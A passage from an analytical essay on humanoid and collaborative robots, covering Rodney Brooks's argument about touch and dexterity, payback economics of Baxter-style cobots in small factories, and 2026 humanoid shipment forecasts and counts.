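High reliability takes a long time to demonstrate. Under a standard statistical rule, a robot that completes n attempts without a failure probably has a true failure rate below 3/n. Showing 99.9 per cent reliability therefore takes about 3,000 perfect attempts in a row, or more than eight hours at 10 seconds each. An hour-long demonstration at that pace contains 360 attempts, so even a flawless one would establish only about 99.2 per cent. Figure deserves credit for showing an uncut hour, because most demonstrations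 are short, edited clips that provide almost no evidence of reliability.

### Brooks's argument about touch

In September 2025 Brooks argued that today's humanoids will not learn dexterity, the ability to handle varied objects with the hands, including by touch and adjustment of grip. His target was the belief that a large enough network, trained on enough video of human hands, will learn to do what the hands do. The argument has three premises:

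1. Earlier successes of machine learning depended on engineers giving the system well-chosen inputs.
2. Human dexterity depends on touch.
3. The data now used to train humanoids contain little or no information about touch.

He concludes that training on these data will not produce dexterous robots, no matter how much companies spend. He also expects the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

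#### Whether learning needs well-chosen inputs

Brooks supports this premise with three cases. Speech recognition systems usually start from sound that engineers have cut into short frames and split into frequency bands, using methods developed for telephone networks. Image recognition networks check every part of a picture for the same patterns, a design inspired by the visual system of cats and monkeys. Language models receive text already divided into word fragments from a set of about 50,000. In all three cases, people had long been able to record the signal and send it to someone else who could understand it, whereas nobody can yet record a touch and play it back.

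One of Brooks's readers replied that language models are a counterexample. Sceptics had long said a machine could not master language from text alone, because words refer to things it has never seen or felt. Brooks says everyone had expected language to need grounding in experience, and that the results surprised him. If text turned out to contain enough information about the world, video might contain enough about touch.

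The reply is good, but it depends on a huge supply of data. The same reader pointed out that the internet provided the text, and no comparable collection of recorded hand skills exists. Engineers can also accept Brooks's premise and choose better inputs. Brooks describes one attempt, from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, in which a person wears a device that holds a robot hand about ten centimetres from their own. The robot hand copies the wearer's finger movements, and its touch sensors record each contact. The wearer feels some of the force through the device's joints.

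#### Whether dexterity needs touch

In Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long. According to Brooks, the hairless skin of a human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors, with about 1,000 at each fingertip.

But the woman did light the match, so her experience shows only that losing touch makes a person much slower and clumsier. She could still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles, so a complete loss might have been worse. However, she had relied on her fingertips all her life and had no time to adapt. A reader made this point to Brooks, arguing that a system trained from the start on other inputs might learn to manage without touch.

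Another reader mentioned Kim Stenger, a law clerk who was born without a sense of touch. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from other people's and would not be enough for many manual jobs. He gave the example of finding an object in a bag by feel and pulling it out, which nobody can do by sight. This is a fair answer to the claim that robots will do everything people do, but it is weaker for the many factory jobs done in full view.

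#### Whether camera data leave out touch

Some of the strongest evidence against Brooks comes from Holson, whose criticisms of training data Brooks had quoted with approval. Holson had written that robots trained by demonstration had no force feedback at the wrist, little control of individual fingers, no sense of touch, and precision of perhaps one to three centimetres. He then published 15 household challenges meant to require better abilities than these, and expected the hardest to take a year or more.

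Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the tasks within about three months, using robots with no force sensing. Holson told Scientific American that he had expected turning a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensing. He now thinks he "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers can do. His admission is more persuasive because he works with Brooks.

The likely explanation is that cameras can record force indirectly. With a camera on the robot's wrist, the model can use images of the rubber fingertips bending and the knife squashing the bread. Baxter's joints use the same principle, measuring force by how far a spring deflects. If a fingertip bends by one millimetre under a force of two newtons, and the camera can detect a movement of 0.1 millimetres, it can detect force changes of about 0.2 newtons. Video of human hands is less useful for this because a camera on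 a worker's head is farther from the fingertips and often sees only the backs of the fingers.

Brooks's third premise is therefore too strong for robots with wrist cameras, though it may hold for the human video that Figure and Tesla favour. He could reply that succeeding about half the time on rehearsed tasks is not dexterity. He warned in his essay that an attractive video of a robot doing one task shows little about how it would do others, and Holson agrees that Physical Intelligence's robot might fail with a different table, sock or lighting. But Brooks told a reader that he was not arguing about speed, only that current approaches "won't be able to learn to do the tasks". Robots trained with these approaches have now learned to do several tasks that seemed to need touch, though they don't always succeed.

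DeepMind's results since then also suggest faster progress than Brooks expected. Success rates rose from zero to 93 per cent for closing a toolbox lid and 52 per cent for sweeping with a brush, both of which involve continuous contact. How far this counts against his argument depends on whether the robots used touch sensors. CATL's battery work may challenge his ten-year forecast more directly, because the company says its humanoids plug in flexible cables, which twist and sag, at human speed with 99 per cent reliability. At 10 seconds a connector, that would still mean a failure about every 17 minutes, and Brooks's forecast was about profit, which a success rate doesn't measure.

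Many useful jobs may also not require human-like dexterity. In a survey after the 2015 picking contest, 15 of 25 teams agreed that human-like hands were not essential for widespread use of robots. The use of warehouse robots with suction cups and other specialised grippers has since confirmed this. This helps humanoid makers less, because a humanoid limited to jobs that suit a simple gripper has to compete with cheaper arms that can use the same gripper.

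A better test of Brooks's argument would be a job in which the robot's hand blocks the camera's view of the point of contact. Rivière and Denain propose having a robot plug three kinds of cable into the cramped inside of a desktop computer, which must then start up normally. When they wrote in February 2026, robots had plugged cables into exposed sockets, but none had attempted the whole job.

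## Demand from small factories: payback and the value of flexibility

The last premise of the 2012 case was that many small factories had suitable work for a cheap, safe and capable robot and would pay for one. Forecasters kept believing this for years. In *Robot takeover of the workplace is speeding up, study says* (2015), Lopes reported that Michael Zinser of BCG expected the business case to be compelling "even for many small and mid-sized manufacturers" within five to ten years. According to MIT Technology Review's *Automation is hitting small US businesses, and—surprise!—it's not all bad* (2018), Liz Reynolds, who ran MIT's Work of the Future task force, said in May 2018 that small firms could now afford the technology. Her colleagues then visited small factories to see the robots and found very few.

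### From interest to a second robot

The best evidence of demand for a robot is a second purchase, because by then the buyer knows what the first one cost to run. Keeping the first robot in use is weaker evidence, buying it is weaker still, and admiring it at a trade show shows only interest.

Interest in robots has always been easy to find. RobCo's *US Businesses Rush to Automate Amid Domestic Manufacturing Drive* describes a survey of 400 American business leaders. A third said their companies used robots, and another 54 per cent were testing robots or planning to use them. RobCo, which sells robots, commissioned the survey. In 2022 ASSEMBLY, a trade magazine, found that 37 per cent of American assembly plants planned to buy robots the next year. Government surveys found that about 8 per cent of manufacturers used any robot in 2022, so either these polls reached unusually keen companies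 or many of the plans were not carried out. Numatic had already seen great interest lead to no sales in its first year with Baxter.

Factories that bought a robot did not always keep using it, either. Three of the four Rethink customers that ASME interviewed were not using their robots. Two had lost the job they bought the robot for, and the third had reconfigured its operation. A robot that anyone could retrain in half an hour should have been most useful when the work changed, but none of the three found another job for it.

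Some buyers bought more robots, though not always from the same maker. Cox expected its next robots to come from Universal. AccuRounds, a small Massachusetts manufacturer, bought a robot to serve a computer-controlled cutting machine and hoped to add an arm to its next machine, according to Cyprus Mail's *The robot apocalypse is hard to find* (2021).

### What $4 an hour left out

Rethink's figure of about $4 an hour for Baxter assumed eight-hour shifts for three years and no integration costs, according to Drives & Controls' *$22,000 robot for SMEs is `the first to apply common sense`*. At 250 working days a year, those shifts total 6,000 hours, so the $22,000 price works out to $3.67 an hour for the robot alone.

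A factory instead needs to know the cost of having the robot do what a person does in an hour. The table below adds the missing costs one at a time, using BCG's estimate of $40,000 for an installed Rethink robot and the 20 per cent longer cycle that Brooks reported at one site. The last two rows are based on the assumptions that the factory has suitable work for half of each shift and that a worker who costs $25 an hour spends six minutes of every running hour refilling trays and clearing jams.

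| Cost added | Calculation | Cost per worker-hour replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Robot only | $22,000 / 6,000 | $3.67 |
| Integration | $40,000 / 6,000 | $6.67 |
| Lower speed | $6.67 × 1.2 | $8.00 |
| Idle time | $8.00 / 0.5 | $16.00 |
| Supervision | $16.00 + (1.2 × $2.50) | $19.00 |

The true cost in this example is about five times the advertised one, excluding repairs and electricity. Idle time adds the most to the cost, although an idle robot wears out more slowly. An owner willing to spread the 6,000 running hours over six years would pay only about $11 per worker-hour.

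At $19 an hour, the robot is still 24 per cent cheaper than the $25 worker, more than BCG's 15 per cent threshold for heavy investment. But an hourly cost doesn't show how long the owner must wait to get the money back.

### How long the robot takes to pay for itself

The payback period is the installed cost divided by the yearly saving:

payback in years = C / [H × (w/r − s × w)]

Here C is the installed cost, H is the number of hours the robot runs in a year, and w is the hourly cost of a worker. The robot's cycle time divided by the worker's is r, and s is the share of each running hour for which somebody has to attend to the robot. For the factory above:

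40,000 / [1,000 × (25/1.2 − 0.1 × 25)] = 40,000 / 18,333 = 2.2 years

That is a payback period of 26 months. On Rethink's assumptions of no integration, no idle time, no supervision and a robot as fast as a person, a buyer would have recovered the $22,000 in just over five months.

Many small manufacturers would have accepted the second figure and rejected the first. Nick Pinkston, whose company Volition makes software for factory automation, told the Cyprus Mail that smaller firms think in payback periods of as little as three to six months. That is one supplier's impression, and some firms evidently wait longer. *A Time to Act* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, quotes an estimate that companies with 150 to 200 employees recover their money in 1.2 to 2 years, and those with 200 to 500 in two to five years. But these figures come from companies that went ahead, and a hesitant owner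 may demand a different payback period before investing.

The next table changes one input of the example at a time.

| Change | Payback |
|---|---|
| None | 26 months |
| Robot needs no supervision | 23 months |
| Robot works as fast as a person | 21 months |
| Worker costs $35 an hour | 19 months |
| Arm costs half as much | 19 months |
| Arm is free | 12 months |
| Robot is busy for a full shift | 13 months |
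| Robot is busy for two full shifts | 6.5 months |
| Robot is busy for a quarter of a shift | 52 months |

Hours of use make the biggest difference. Keeping the robot busy all day shortens the payback period almost as much as getting the arm for free, and even with a free arm the owner would need a year to recover the cost of integration. Supervision has little effect in this example only because the example assumes so little of it. If somebody had to attend to the robot for 50 minutes of every hour, the saving would disappear and the robot would not pay for itself at any price.

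Large factories can often run a robot for two shifts on the same part. The main difficulty for a small factory is finding enough work to keep a robot running.

### Why small factories could not fill the hours

*Manufacturing in America* (Berger, Sanneman and colleagues, 2020) reports on visits to 44 manufacturers in Ohio, Massachusetts and Arizona between 2018 and early 2020, 34 of which had fewer than 500 employees. The researchers asked each company what technology it had bought in the past five years. One Ohio car-parts supplier that Japanese owners had taken over had 105 robots. The other small Ohio firms had bought one robot between them, the Massachusetts firms one and the Arizona firms three.

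The Cyprus Mail gives slightly higher numbers for the last two states, but both accounts suggest that about six of the 34 firms had bought any robot. The sample is small and only partly random, so the proportion means little, but the owners' reasons are more useful.

Most of these firms were suppliers that made many different parts in small batches. One Arizona company with 225 employees made about 16,000 versions of a force sensor. It used robots for the versions it sold in large numbers, and workers assembled the rest by hand under magnification.

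Owners therefore waited for one order big enough to pay for the machine. Waldman-Brown (2020), in *Redeployment or Robocalypse*, interviewed 21 Ohio manufacturers for the same project, and five described needing such an "anchor job". One had wanted a cobot to replace temporary workers on an assembly line, but his customer placed its order in pieces. By the time he knew how large the job was, it was too late to buy the robot. A maker of metal roofing parts told Berger and colleagues that he "really wanted" a robot and had once almost won a big enough job.

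Gent Machine, a 55-person firm in Cleveland, shows why owners were cautious. It made fasteners for Tesla's battery packs for about eight years and twice considered automating the assembly line. With a payback period of 26 months, a robot would have paid for itself more than three times in those eight years. But Tesla never promised that the work would last, and in 2021 it stopped buying from the firm. Rich Gent, who runs the company with his brother, said he would definitely have automated if he had known how long the contract would last, but he did not regret his caution.

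Engineering staff were scarce too. A family firm that bought a welding robot for naval work had only five people who could use it, all graduate welding engineers. An Arizona company took almost seven years to find the one operation its robot could do well, and its managers blamed their "hubris" in expecting it to do more. Hiring an integrator would have supplied the missing skills, but several owners feared that integrators would share their firms' methods with competitors.

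Many owners also avoided debt, but a shortage of money can't be the whole explanation. Between 2011 and 2019, Gent Machine spent about $500,000 a year on equipment. It paid $1.6 million, the price of 40 installed Baxters, for a single cutting machine controlled by computer. The machine reduced the time to make a Tesla part from 38 seconds to seven, and when Tesla left, the company found another part to make on it.

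### Robot use by firm size

Government surveys cover far more firms than the MIT visits and show that robot use rises steeply with firm size. The figures below cover American companies in all industries and come from *Use of robotics as a production technology for goods and services*, by NCSES, the federal science statistics agency. Over 300,000 firms answered its survey, according to *Automation and the Workforce* (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). Each percentage combines low, moderate and high use, and the last column multiplies it by the number of companies.

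| Employees | Companies | Using robots, 2016–18 | Implied number of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 2,667,724 | 1.2% | 32,000 |
| 20–49 | 402,199 | 2.8% | 11,300 |
| 50–99 | 119,497 | 5.0% | 6,000 |
| 100–249 | 65,565 | 7.2% | 4,700 |
| 250–499 | 18,897 | 10.4% | 2,000 |
| 1,000–4,999 | 6,199 | 14.2% | 900 |
| 25,000 or more | 358 | 26.1% | 90 |

Small firms rarely used robots, but they were so numerous that they made up most of the users. The figure for the smallest group is doubtful, because if just 1% of those firms reported using robots by mistake, the count would include about 27,000 false users.

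For the 2023 survey, NCSES contacted 850,000 businesses and received 490,000 responses. *The Robots Nobody Bought*, an essay on the results, reports that 1.3 per cent of all firms and 8.3 per cent of manufacturers used robots in 2022. Manufacturers were not avoiding machinery in general, since about 30 per cent used other specialised equipment. More than half of manufacturers called robots "not applicable" to their business. The essay points out that this answer could come from a factory whose work no robot can do, or from one that decided against robots because of the installation cost.

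The essay then excludes firms that answered "not applicable" or didn't know. Among the rest, about 19 per cent of the smallest firms used robots, compared with 79 per cent of the largest. For software, the figures were 78 and 92 per cent. This suggests that size matters much more for robots than for software, even among firms that could use both, though the figures for the very largest firms come from few responses.

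The Census Bureau's *Manufacturing Industrial Robotic Equipment* (2025) looks at factories instead of companies. It counts a plant as having robots if the plant was running any, buying any or spending money on robotic equipment in 2022. By that measure, 6.4 per cent of American plants had robots ten years after Baxter's launch. The share was 1.6 per cent among plants with five workers or fewer and 41 per cent among those with at least a thousand.

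Robot adoption also rises with business size in Canada. Chatti, Di Marco and Li (2024), in *Robotics Technologies Adoption*, found robots in 1.6 per cent of businesses with 10 to 99 employees, 5.3 per cent of medium-sized ones and 9.1 per cent of large ones. Their definition includes self-driving vehicles and some AI systems, so these percentages aren't comparable with the American ones. Among businesses that had adopted robots, about a fifth of both small and large ones complained of low returns or long payback. These figures leave out firms that rejected robots for that reason, so they don't show that payback mattered equally to small and large firms.

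Plant size may partly stand in for other factors, such as location. In *Robot Hubs*, Brynjolfsson, Buffington and colleagues used 2018 data from about 35,000 American plants and found that robots clustered in certain areas, even after allowing for the mix of industries. An area with at least one integrator was about 24 percentage points more likely to be a cluster. Integrators may make robots easier to adopt, or they may set up where the customers are. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that larger plants had more robots per employee, and suggested that robots may make sense only above a minimum plant size.

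### What flexibility was worth

Rethink expected easy retraining to solve the problem of small batches. But Maeder, the Rethink investor, said that manufacturers rarely moved their production lines and cared little about retraining speed. The MIT visits partly support him, since the few small firms with robots used each one for a single operation. Berger and colleagues, however, attribute this to the fact that changing a robot's job was expensive and took skills the firms lacked, so the firms may have wanted flexibility but been unable to get it.

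The payback example shows how both could be right. Each hour the robot runs saves $18.33, so a 100-hour job saves about $1,830. Teaching the robot in half an hour instead of a day saves $188 in labor at $25 an hour. That helps, but if the new job needs a gripper or fixture that costs $2,000, more than the robot saves by running, the factory loses money on the job however quickly a worker can teach the robot.

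Brooks's two-hour job looks worse. It saves about $37, less $12.50 for the half hour spent teaching the robot. The factory would need about 1,650 such jobs, all using the same gripper, to recover $40,000. Rethink had made two-hour jobs possible to automate profitably, which a robot that took a day to program could not do, but the savings were small.

Quick teaching was therefore most valuable to firms that changed jobs often and could keep the same gripper and fixtures. Praxis, the packaging company that praised Baxter's flexibility, may have been one of them. Manufacturers also valued other kinds of flexibility. Managers at German companies told Berger and colleagues that they wanted automation so they could make more kinds of product and fill smaller orders, and one described a batch of one as the goal. Gent's cutting machine gave him the flexibility that mattered to him because it could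 make different parts for different customers.

### Buyers and the shortage of workers

The companies that did buy cobots mostly used them for steady, simple tasks. In one of Waldman-Brown's examples, a cobot loaded or rearranged metal parts for another machine. The company bought it to improve speed, precision and staff retention, and the workers it replaced moved to other jobs. In 2014 Brooks told Xconomy that Baxter was selling best in warehousing, consumer goods and plastics. By then Rethink had given up on some other markets and laid off about 20 of its 90 employees.

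A shortage of workers can make the payback period much shorter. If a factory can't fill a job, the robot is worth more than a wage because it lets the factory sell goods it otherwise couldn't make. If each hour of lost work costs the firm $50 in profit and supervision still costs $25 an hour, the payback period in the example falls from 26 months to 12.

Vickers Engineering, a medium-sized machining firm, bought robots because it could not keep people in dull, repetitive jobs. It then won new business and hired more people than before, according to a letter in *Supplementary Supporting Materials Regarding Robotics Use Questions*. The letter came from RIA, a robotics trade group that wanted to publicise such stories, so Vickers was probably not a typical buyer.

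Labour appears to have been one of several motives for adopting robots. The Census Bureau (2025) reports that about 51 per cent of American businesses that adopted robots did so to automate work that people had been doing, while 42 per cent wanted better products and 44 per cent wanted more reliable processes.

But a labour shortage was not enough by itself to make small factories buy robots. When Waldman-Brown did her interviews, Ohio's unemployment rate was 4 to 5 per cent and most of the owners were trying to hire. They had a strong reason to automate, yet they bought almost no robots. Part of the trouble was a shortage of people to program them. Ryan Kelly of the Association for Manufacturing Technology, a trade group, told the Cyprus Mail that software was making robots easier to program, but that there were not nearly enough people to do it.

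### Whether the demand was absent, delayed or for something else

There was demand, as Universal's sales show. American manufacturers spent $3.9 billion on robotic equipment in 2022, and plants with 100 to 500 workers accounted for more than a third of that. Many of those plants belong to firms with fewer than 500 employees, the group Rethink was aiming at. The mistake was to treat that group as one market, because a 300-person plant may have a part that keeps a robot busy all day, while a 20-person workshop usually does not.

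The case that demand was only delayed is weaker. In 2020, for the first time, companies outside the car industry placed most of North America's robot orders, and Jeff Burnstein, who led the industry's trade association, said small and medium-sized companies had more robots than ever. But the share of American firms using robots was 1.8 per cent in the 2016–18 survey and 1.3 per cent in 2022. Changes in the questionnaire may explain the apparent fall, but a boom among small firms should still have been visible.

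The best explanation is that most of the demand was for a different product from the one predicted. Mid-sized manufacturers wanted a precise arm that could do one job reliably for years, which Universal Robots sold. The smallest firms wanted a machine that could switch between parts without new grippers, fixtures or specialists, but nobody sold such a robot in the 2010s.

Supporters of AI-driven robots now promise that machine. They argue, according to AMT, that programming costs too much for small firms with many different tasks, and that only a general-purpose "AI brain" can solve the problem. If such a robot could fill the other half of the shift in the example with no new equipment, the payback period would fall from 26 months to 13. That might satisfy a company with 200 employees, but it would still be too long for an owner who wants the money back in six months.

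## What current humanoid forecasts assume, and how many robots are at work

Most current forecasts for humanoid robots depend less on small factories than the 2012 case did. In these forecasts, the first buyers are car plants and large warehouses, because they can keep a robot busy for two or three shifts a day. In November 2026, JPMorgan predicted that US humanoid production would reach 300,000 to 400,000 a year by 2030 and 1.5 million by 2035 (Gunn, 2026, *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 units by 2030, JPMorgan says*).

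### The main forecasts

Other forecasters count sales or shipments, usually for the whole world. Fortune (2026) reported Bank of America's forecast in March, and Shanghai Municipal Government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026) gave one from the research firm Omdia. Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) reported Morgan Stanley's figures for China. TechNode (2026) reported a forecast from the research firm Smart Analytics Global, and Assembly Magazine reported one from IDTechEx, also a research firm. IDC (2026) and Roland Berger (2026) published their own.

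The last column of the table shows how fast the market would have to grow each year from 2026, when worldwide shipments will probably be about 50,000. For JPMorgan's forecast, the starting point is about 1,500 robots, because Smart Analytics Global found that Chinese companies made more than 97 per cent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of the year.

| Forecaster | Quantity | Forecast | Growth needed per year |
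|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | Made in the US, 2030 | 300,000–400,000 | about 280–300% |
| Bank of America | Shipped worldwide, 2030 | 1.2 million | 121% |
| Roland Berger, baseline | Sold worldwide, 2030 | 1 million | 111% |
| IDC | Shipped worldwide, 2030 | over 510,000 | 79% |
| Smart Analytics Global | Shipped worldwide, 2030 | 500,000 | 78% |
| Morgan Stanley | Sold in China, 2030 | 446,000 | 73% |
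| Roland Berger, baseline | Sold worldwide, 2035 | 10 million | 80% |
| Omdia | Shipped worldwide, 2035 | 2.6 million | 55% |
| IDTechEx | Shipped worldwide, 2036 | nearly 1.8 million | 43% |

The forecasts for 2030 differ by a factor of more than two, and those for the mid-2030s by a factor of more than five. Roland Berger also gives an optimistic scenario of three million robots in 2030 and 30 million in 2035. Even its baseline for 2035 is about 16 times the number of industrial robots that factories installed in 2025.

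Forecasts of humanoid shipments for 2026 alone have erred in both directions, whereas the errors in cobot forecasts were nearly all on the optimistic side. Bank of America expected 90,000 shipments, which now looks nearly twice as high as it should have been. The Swiss bank UBS's forecast of 30,000, reported in *UBS Identifies When Humanoid Robots Will Invade Factory Floors* (2026), was much too low. Morgan Stanley first forecast 14,000 for China, then doubled that to 28,000 and later raised it to 50,000.

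UBS, more cautious than most forecasters, expected only a small proportion of the robots to manage simple tasks on their own outside entertainment and robot training. Brooks is more sceptical and puts the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity more than ten years away.

### What the makers have promised

JPMorgan's forecast depends heavily on Tesla. Most other American makers are aiming for only 10,000 to 30,000 robots a year, according to 中金在线's *摩根大通预计美国人形机器人2030年产量达40万台 2035年市场规模或逼近300亿美元* (2026), a Chinese account of the bank's report. JPMorgan picked out five American makers, Tesla, Agility, Boston Dynamics, Figure and Apptronik. If the last four each built 30,000, Tesla would have to build between 180,000 and 280,000 to reach the forecast total. The others may raise their targets before 2030.

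Tesla's forecasts for its Optimus robot have a mixed record. In August 2021 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company would probably have a prototype the following year, and it showed one walking in September 2022. In January 2025 Musk told investors that Tesla would build several thousand that year and have them doing useful work by the end of it. Omdia counted a few hundred shipments or fewer each for Tesla and Figure in 2025, according to a June article in Fortune (2026). That count may leave out robots that Tesla kept for its own factories, but there is no evidence that the company built several thousand.

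Tesla has since planned a production line for a million robots a year, to start at the end of 2026. That is about 20 times what the whole industry will ship this year. A factory's capacity is weak evidence of demand, because a company has to build the line before it knows how many robots it can sell.

Chinese makers have a better record on volume. Counterpoint Research (2026) reports that the Shenzhen company UBTech raised its 2026 target for Walker S factory robots to 5,000, up from between 2,000 and 3,000. AgiBot, the largest maker, had built 20,000 humanoids by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

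### How many humanoids makers have shipped

Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Manufacturers would have to ship only about 12,000 more in the last quarter to reach Counterpoint's forecast of more than 50,000 for the year.

Nobody has an exact count. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compared three counts of shipments in the first half of the year. Smart Analytics Global reported 19,100 and Counterpoint 22,000, while a Chinese industry alliance reported more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. IDC's figures, in TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026), imply a world total of about 24,000. IDC put China's share at 77.9 per cent and Smart Analytics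 Global put it at 97 per cent, perhaps because one firm counted robots by where they were sold and the other by who made them. If IDC counted by maker, American production could be several times higher than 1,500, and JPMorgan's forecast would require growth closer to 130 per cent a year.

All the counts show very fast growth. Shipments in the first half of 2026 were nearly four times those of a year earlier. Makers will probably ship almost as many humanoids in 2026 as they shipped cobots in 2025, and earn more revenue from them. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* reports that Smart Analytics Global expects revenue of about $1.6 billion from nearly 60,000 robots. Cobot makers took in a little over $1.2 billion in 2025, about 17 years after Universal sold its first arm.

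### What the robots are for

Cobots mostly went to factories, though, and most humanoids do not. Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of 2026 gives the approximate numbers below.

| Use | Share of shipments | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, performance, data collection and research | over 60% | over 13,000 |
| Service and guiding visitors | about 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | 2,900 |
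| Warehousing and logistics | 5% | 1,100 |

About 4,000 humanoids therefore went to factories and warehouses in six months, while factories installed about 300,000 industrial robots. Ethan Qi of Counterpoint said industrial and logistics use was still mainly pilot projects, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). He expected a clearer expansion in the first half of 2027.

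In Smart Analytics Global's breakdown, by contrast, industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70 per cent of shipments, up from about half the year before. The two firms may be sorting the same robots into different groups, since a robot that a shopping centre rents to dance is also in commercial use. IDC's April analysis supports Counterpoint, with performances, education, data collection and guided tours making up more than 85 per cent of deployments.

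A humanoid can earn money by dancing or do routine paid work fetching medicine in a pharmacy, but neither shows that it can do a factory job at a worker's pace. Robots sold for data collection are even weaker evidence. Developers buy them to record the demonstrations that train future robots, so these sales depend on the industry's confidence in later sales. If that confidence fell, developers would stop buying them before any factory had cancelled an order. Baxter's sales to universities at least did not depend on its prospects in industry.

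Third-quarter growth came mainly from shops, theme parks and public venues. Based on Counterpoint's market-share figures, UBTech's shipments rose from roughly 500 a quarter in the first half to about 3,200 in the third quarter. This increase was about half of the whole market's rise over its first-half quarterly average. Infox.ru credited UBTech's growth to a new line of lifelike robots that interact with visitors, rather than its factory robots.

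Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* predicted that total installations would pass 100,000 by 2027, and that logistics, manufacturing and car-making would take 72 per cent of that year's robots. The total now looks too low, since makers will have shipped about 66,000 by the end of 2026. For the 72 per cent forecast to be right, the industrial share would have to quadruple in about a year.

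### Humanoids in factories and warehouses

The best-documented factory trial is Figure's at the BMW plant in Spartanburg. Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts into a welding fixture in about 1,250 hours, spread over 11 months. That is about 72 parts an hour. The robots worked on a real production line, but 1,250 hours is only about 31 working weeks for one person, and they did a single task with parts that arrived in known places.

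In China, AgiBot has groups of G2 robots on Longcheer's consumer electronics lines and Joyson's car component lines. Galbot tested its S1 on lines at the battery maker CATL. The S1 has two arms and wheels instead of legs, so it resembles Baxter on a mobile base more than a walking person. Counterpoint reports good results from both robot makers but gives no hours, output or failure rates. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, quotes the founder of UBTech as calling humanoids in Chinese factories "only half as efficient as humans". UBTech makes humanoids and has an incentive to overstate their efficiency, so this figure is probably not too low.

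In the largest recent American plan, the logistics company GXO and Apptronik intend to deploy up to 1,000 Apollo robots over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). The trials will start in working warehouses in 2027, and the rollout would begin in North America late that year. The robots will pick goods, move cases and totes, pack and sort. Each use has to meet agreed targets for productivity, safety and operations. GXO will rent the robots from Apptronik as a service, so Apptronik would bear much of the loss if they stand idle.

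GXO has worked with Apptronik since 2024 and still wants more trials, so its caution deserves some weight. An agreement for a thousand robots over four years averages 250 a year. Reaching JPMorgan's lower figure for 2030 would take 1,200 agreements of that size running at the same time, and few warehouse operators in the world are as big as GXO.

### The growth rates compared with cobots

Barclays' forecast required cobot revenue to grow by 92 per cent a year until 2020 and about 30 per cent a year after that. Actual growth until 2020 was roughly 40 per cent a year.

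The humanoid forecasts for 2030, excluding JPMorgan's, require annual growth of between 73 and 121 per cent. Even the lowest of these rates is well above cobots' fastest growth. If humanoid shipments grew from 50,000 at 40 per cent a year, they would reach about 190,000 in 2030, less than two-fifths of IDC's forecast.

JPMorgan's forecast has the same shape as Barclays' did. Production almost quadruples every year until 2030, then grows by 30 to 38 per cent a year. The early growth is conceivable because the base is only 1,500 robots, which one working factory could multiply. But most of the forecast depends on those four years, and nobody has yet built humanoids in America in large numbers.

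Counterpoint expects humanoid shipments in 2026 to be about three times those of 2025, and cobots never grew that fast at a comparable size. A forecast of 79 per cent growth a year therefore already assumes a sharp slowdown.

Past growth and predicted growth come from different buyers. If each type of buyer keeps the share Counterpoint gave for the first half, factories and warehouses will take about 9,000 humanoids in 2026. If IDC's forecast of 510,000 robots in 2030 is right and 72 per cent of them go to industry, the share Counterpoint predicted for 2027, industrial shipments would have to grow by about 150 per cent a year.

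### Why cobots alone are a weak base rate

One disappointing technology is weak evidence of how often forecasts of this kind fail. If we start with no opinion about the failure rate and see a single failure, a standard Bayesian calculation gives a rate anywhere between 16 and 99 per cent. Counting the many cobot forecasts separately adds little evidence, because they were all about the same market and failed together. Someone who already expects humanoids to disappoint would also naturally choose cobots as the example.

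Other comparisons give different answers.

Amazon bought Kiva Systems, which made wheeled warehouse robots, for $775 million in 2012, the year of Baxter's launch. Amazon deployed its millionth robot in 2025, according to The Robot Report (2026). Robots can evidently spread fast when they do a useful job. But Amazon was a single buyer that designed its warehouses around the machines, and humanoid makers promise that customers will not have to design their workplaces around the robots.

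Self-driving taxis are a closer comparison to humanoids in one respect, because they also rely on learned perception and must rarely fail. The industry missed its early dates by years. Waymo then began to expand, offering motorway trips to some riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles and preparing to launch in Tokyo and London. If humanoids follow the same pattern, they will arrive later than predicted and spread one place at a time.

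Bank of America forecasts steeper growth for humanoids than electric cars had. The two share many parts, but an electric car could do a petrol car's job from the day it was sold, so buyers had to weigh only price, range and charging. A factory first has to find out whether a humanoid can do the work.

Conventional industrial robots also belong on the list, because they exceeded BCG's forecast. A fair base rate would require a similar list, with technologies chosen by a rule that ignores how they turned out. Even these few cases cast doubt on the claims that such forecasts always fail and that humanoids are sure to follow the fastest example.

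### When a humanoid pays for itself

JPMorgan estimates that humanoids already cost nearly as little as human labour, and that each customer could save about $100,000 a year by running them over several shifts. Whether that is plausible depends on speed and supervision as well as price. The payback formula for a cobot needs one addition, a yearly sum M for maintenance:

payback in years = C / [H × (w/r − s × w) − M]

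Take a humanoid that costs $100,000 installed (C) and lasts five years. That is below the price of Agility's Digit but far above a small Unitree. The warehouse schedules it for two shifts, or 4,000 hours a year, and it runs for 80 per cent of them, so H is 3,200. It works at half a person's speed (r = 2), as UBTech's founder described. One worker, who costs $25 an hour (w), looks after ten robots (s = 0.1), and maintenance costs a tenth of the installed price each year:

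100,000 / [3,200 × (25/2 − 0.1 × 25) − 10,000] = 100,000 / 22,000 = 4.5 years

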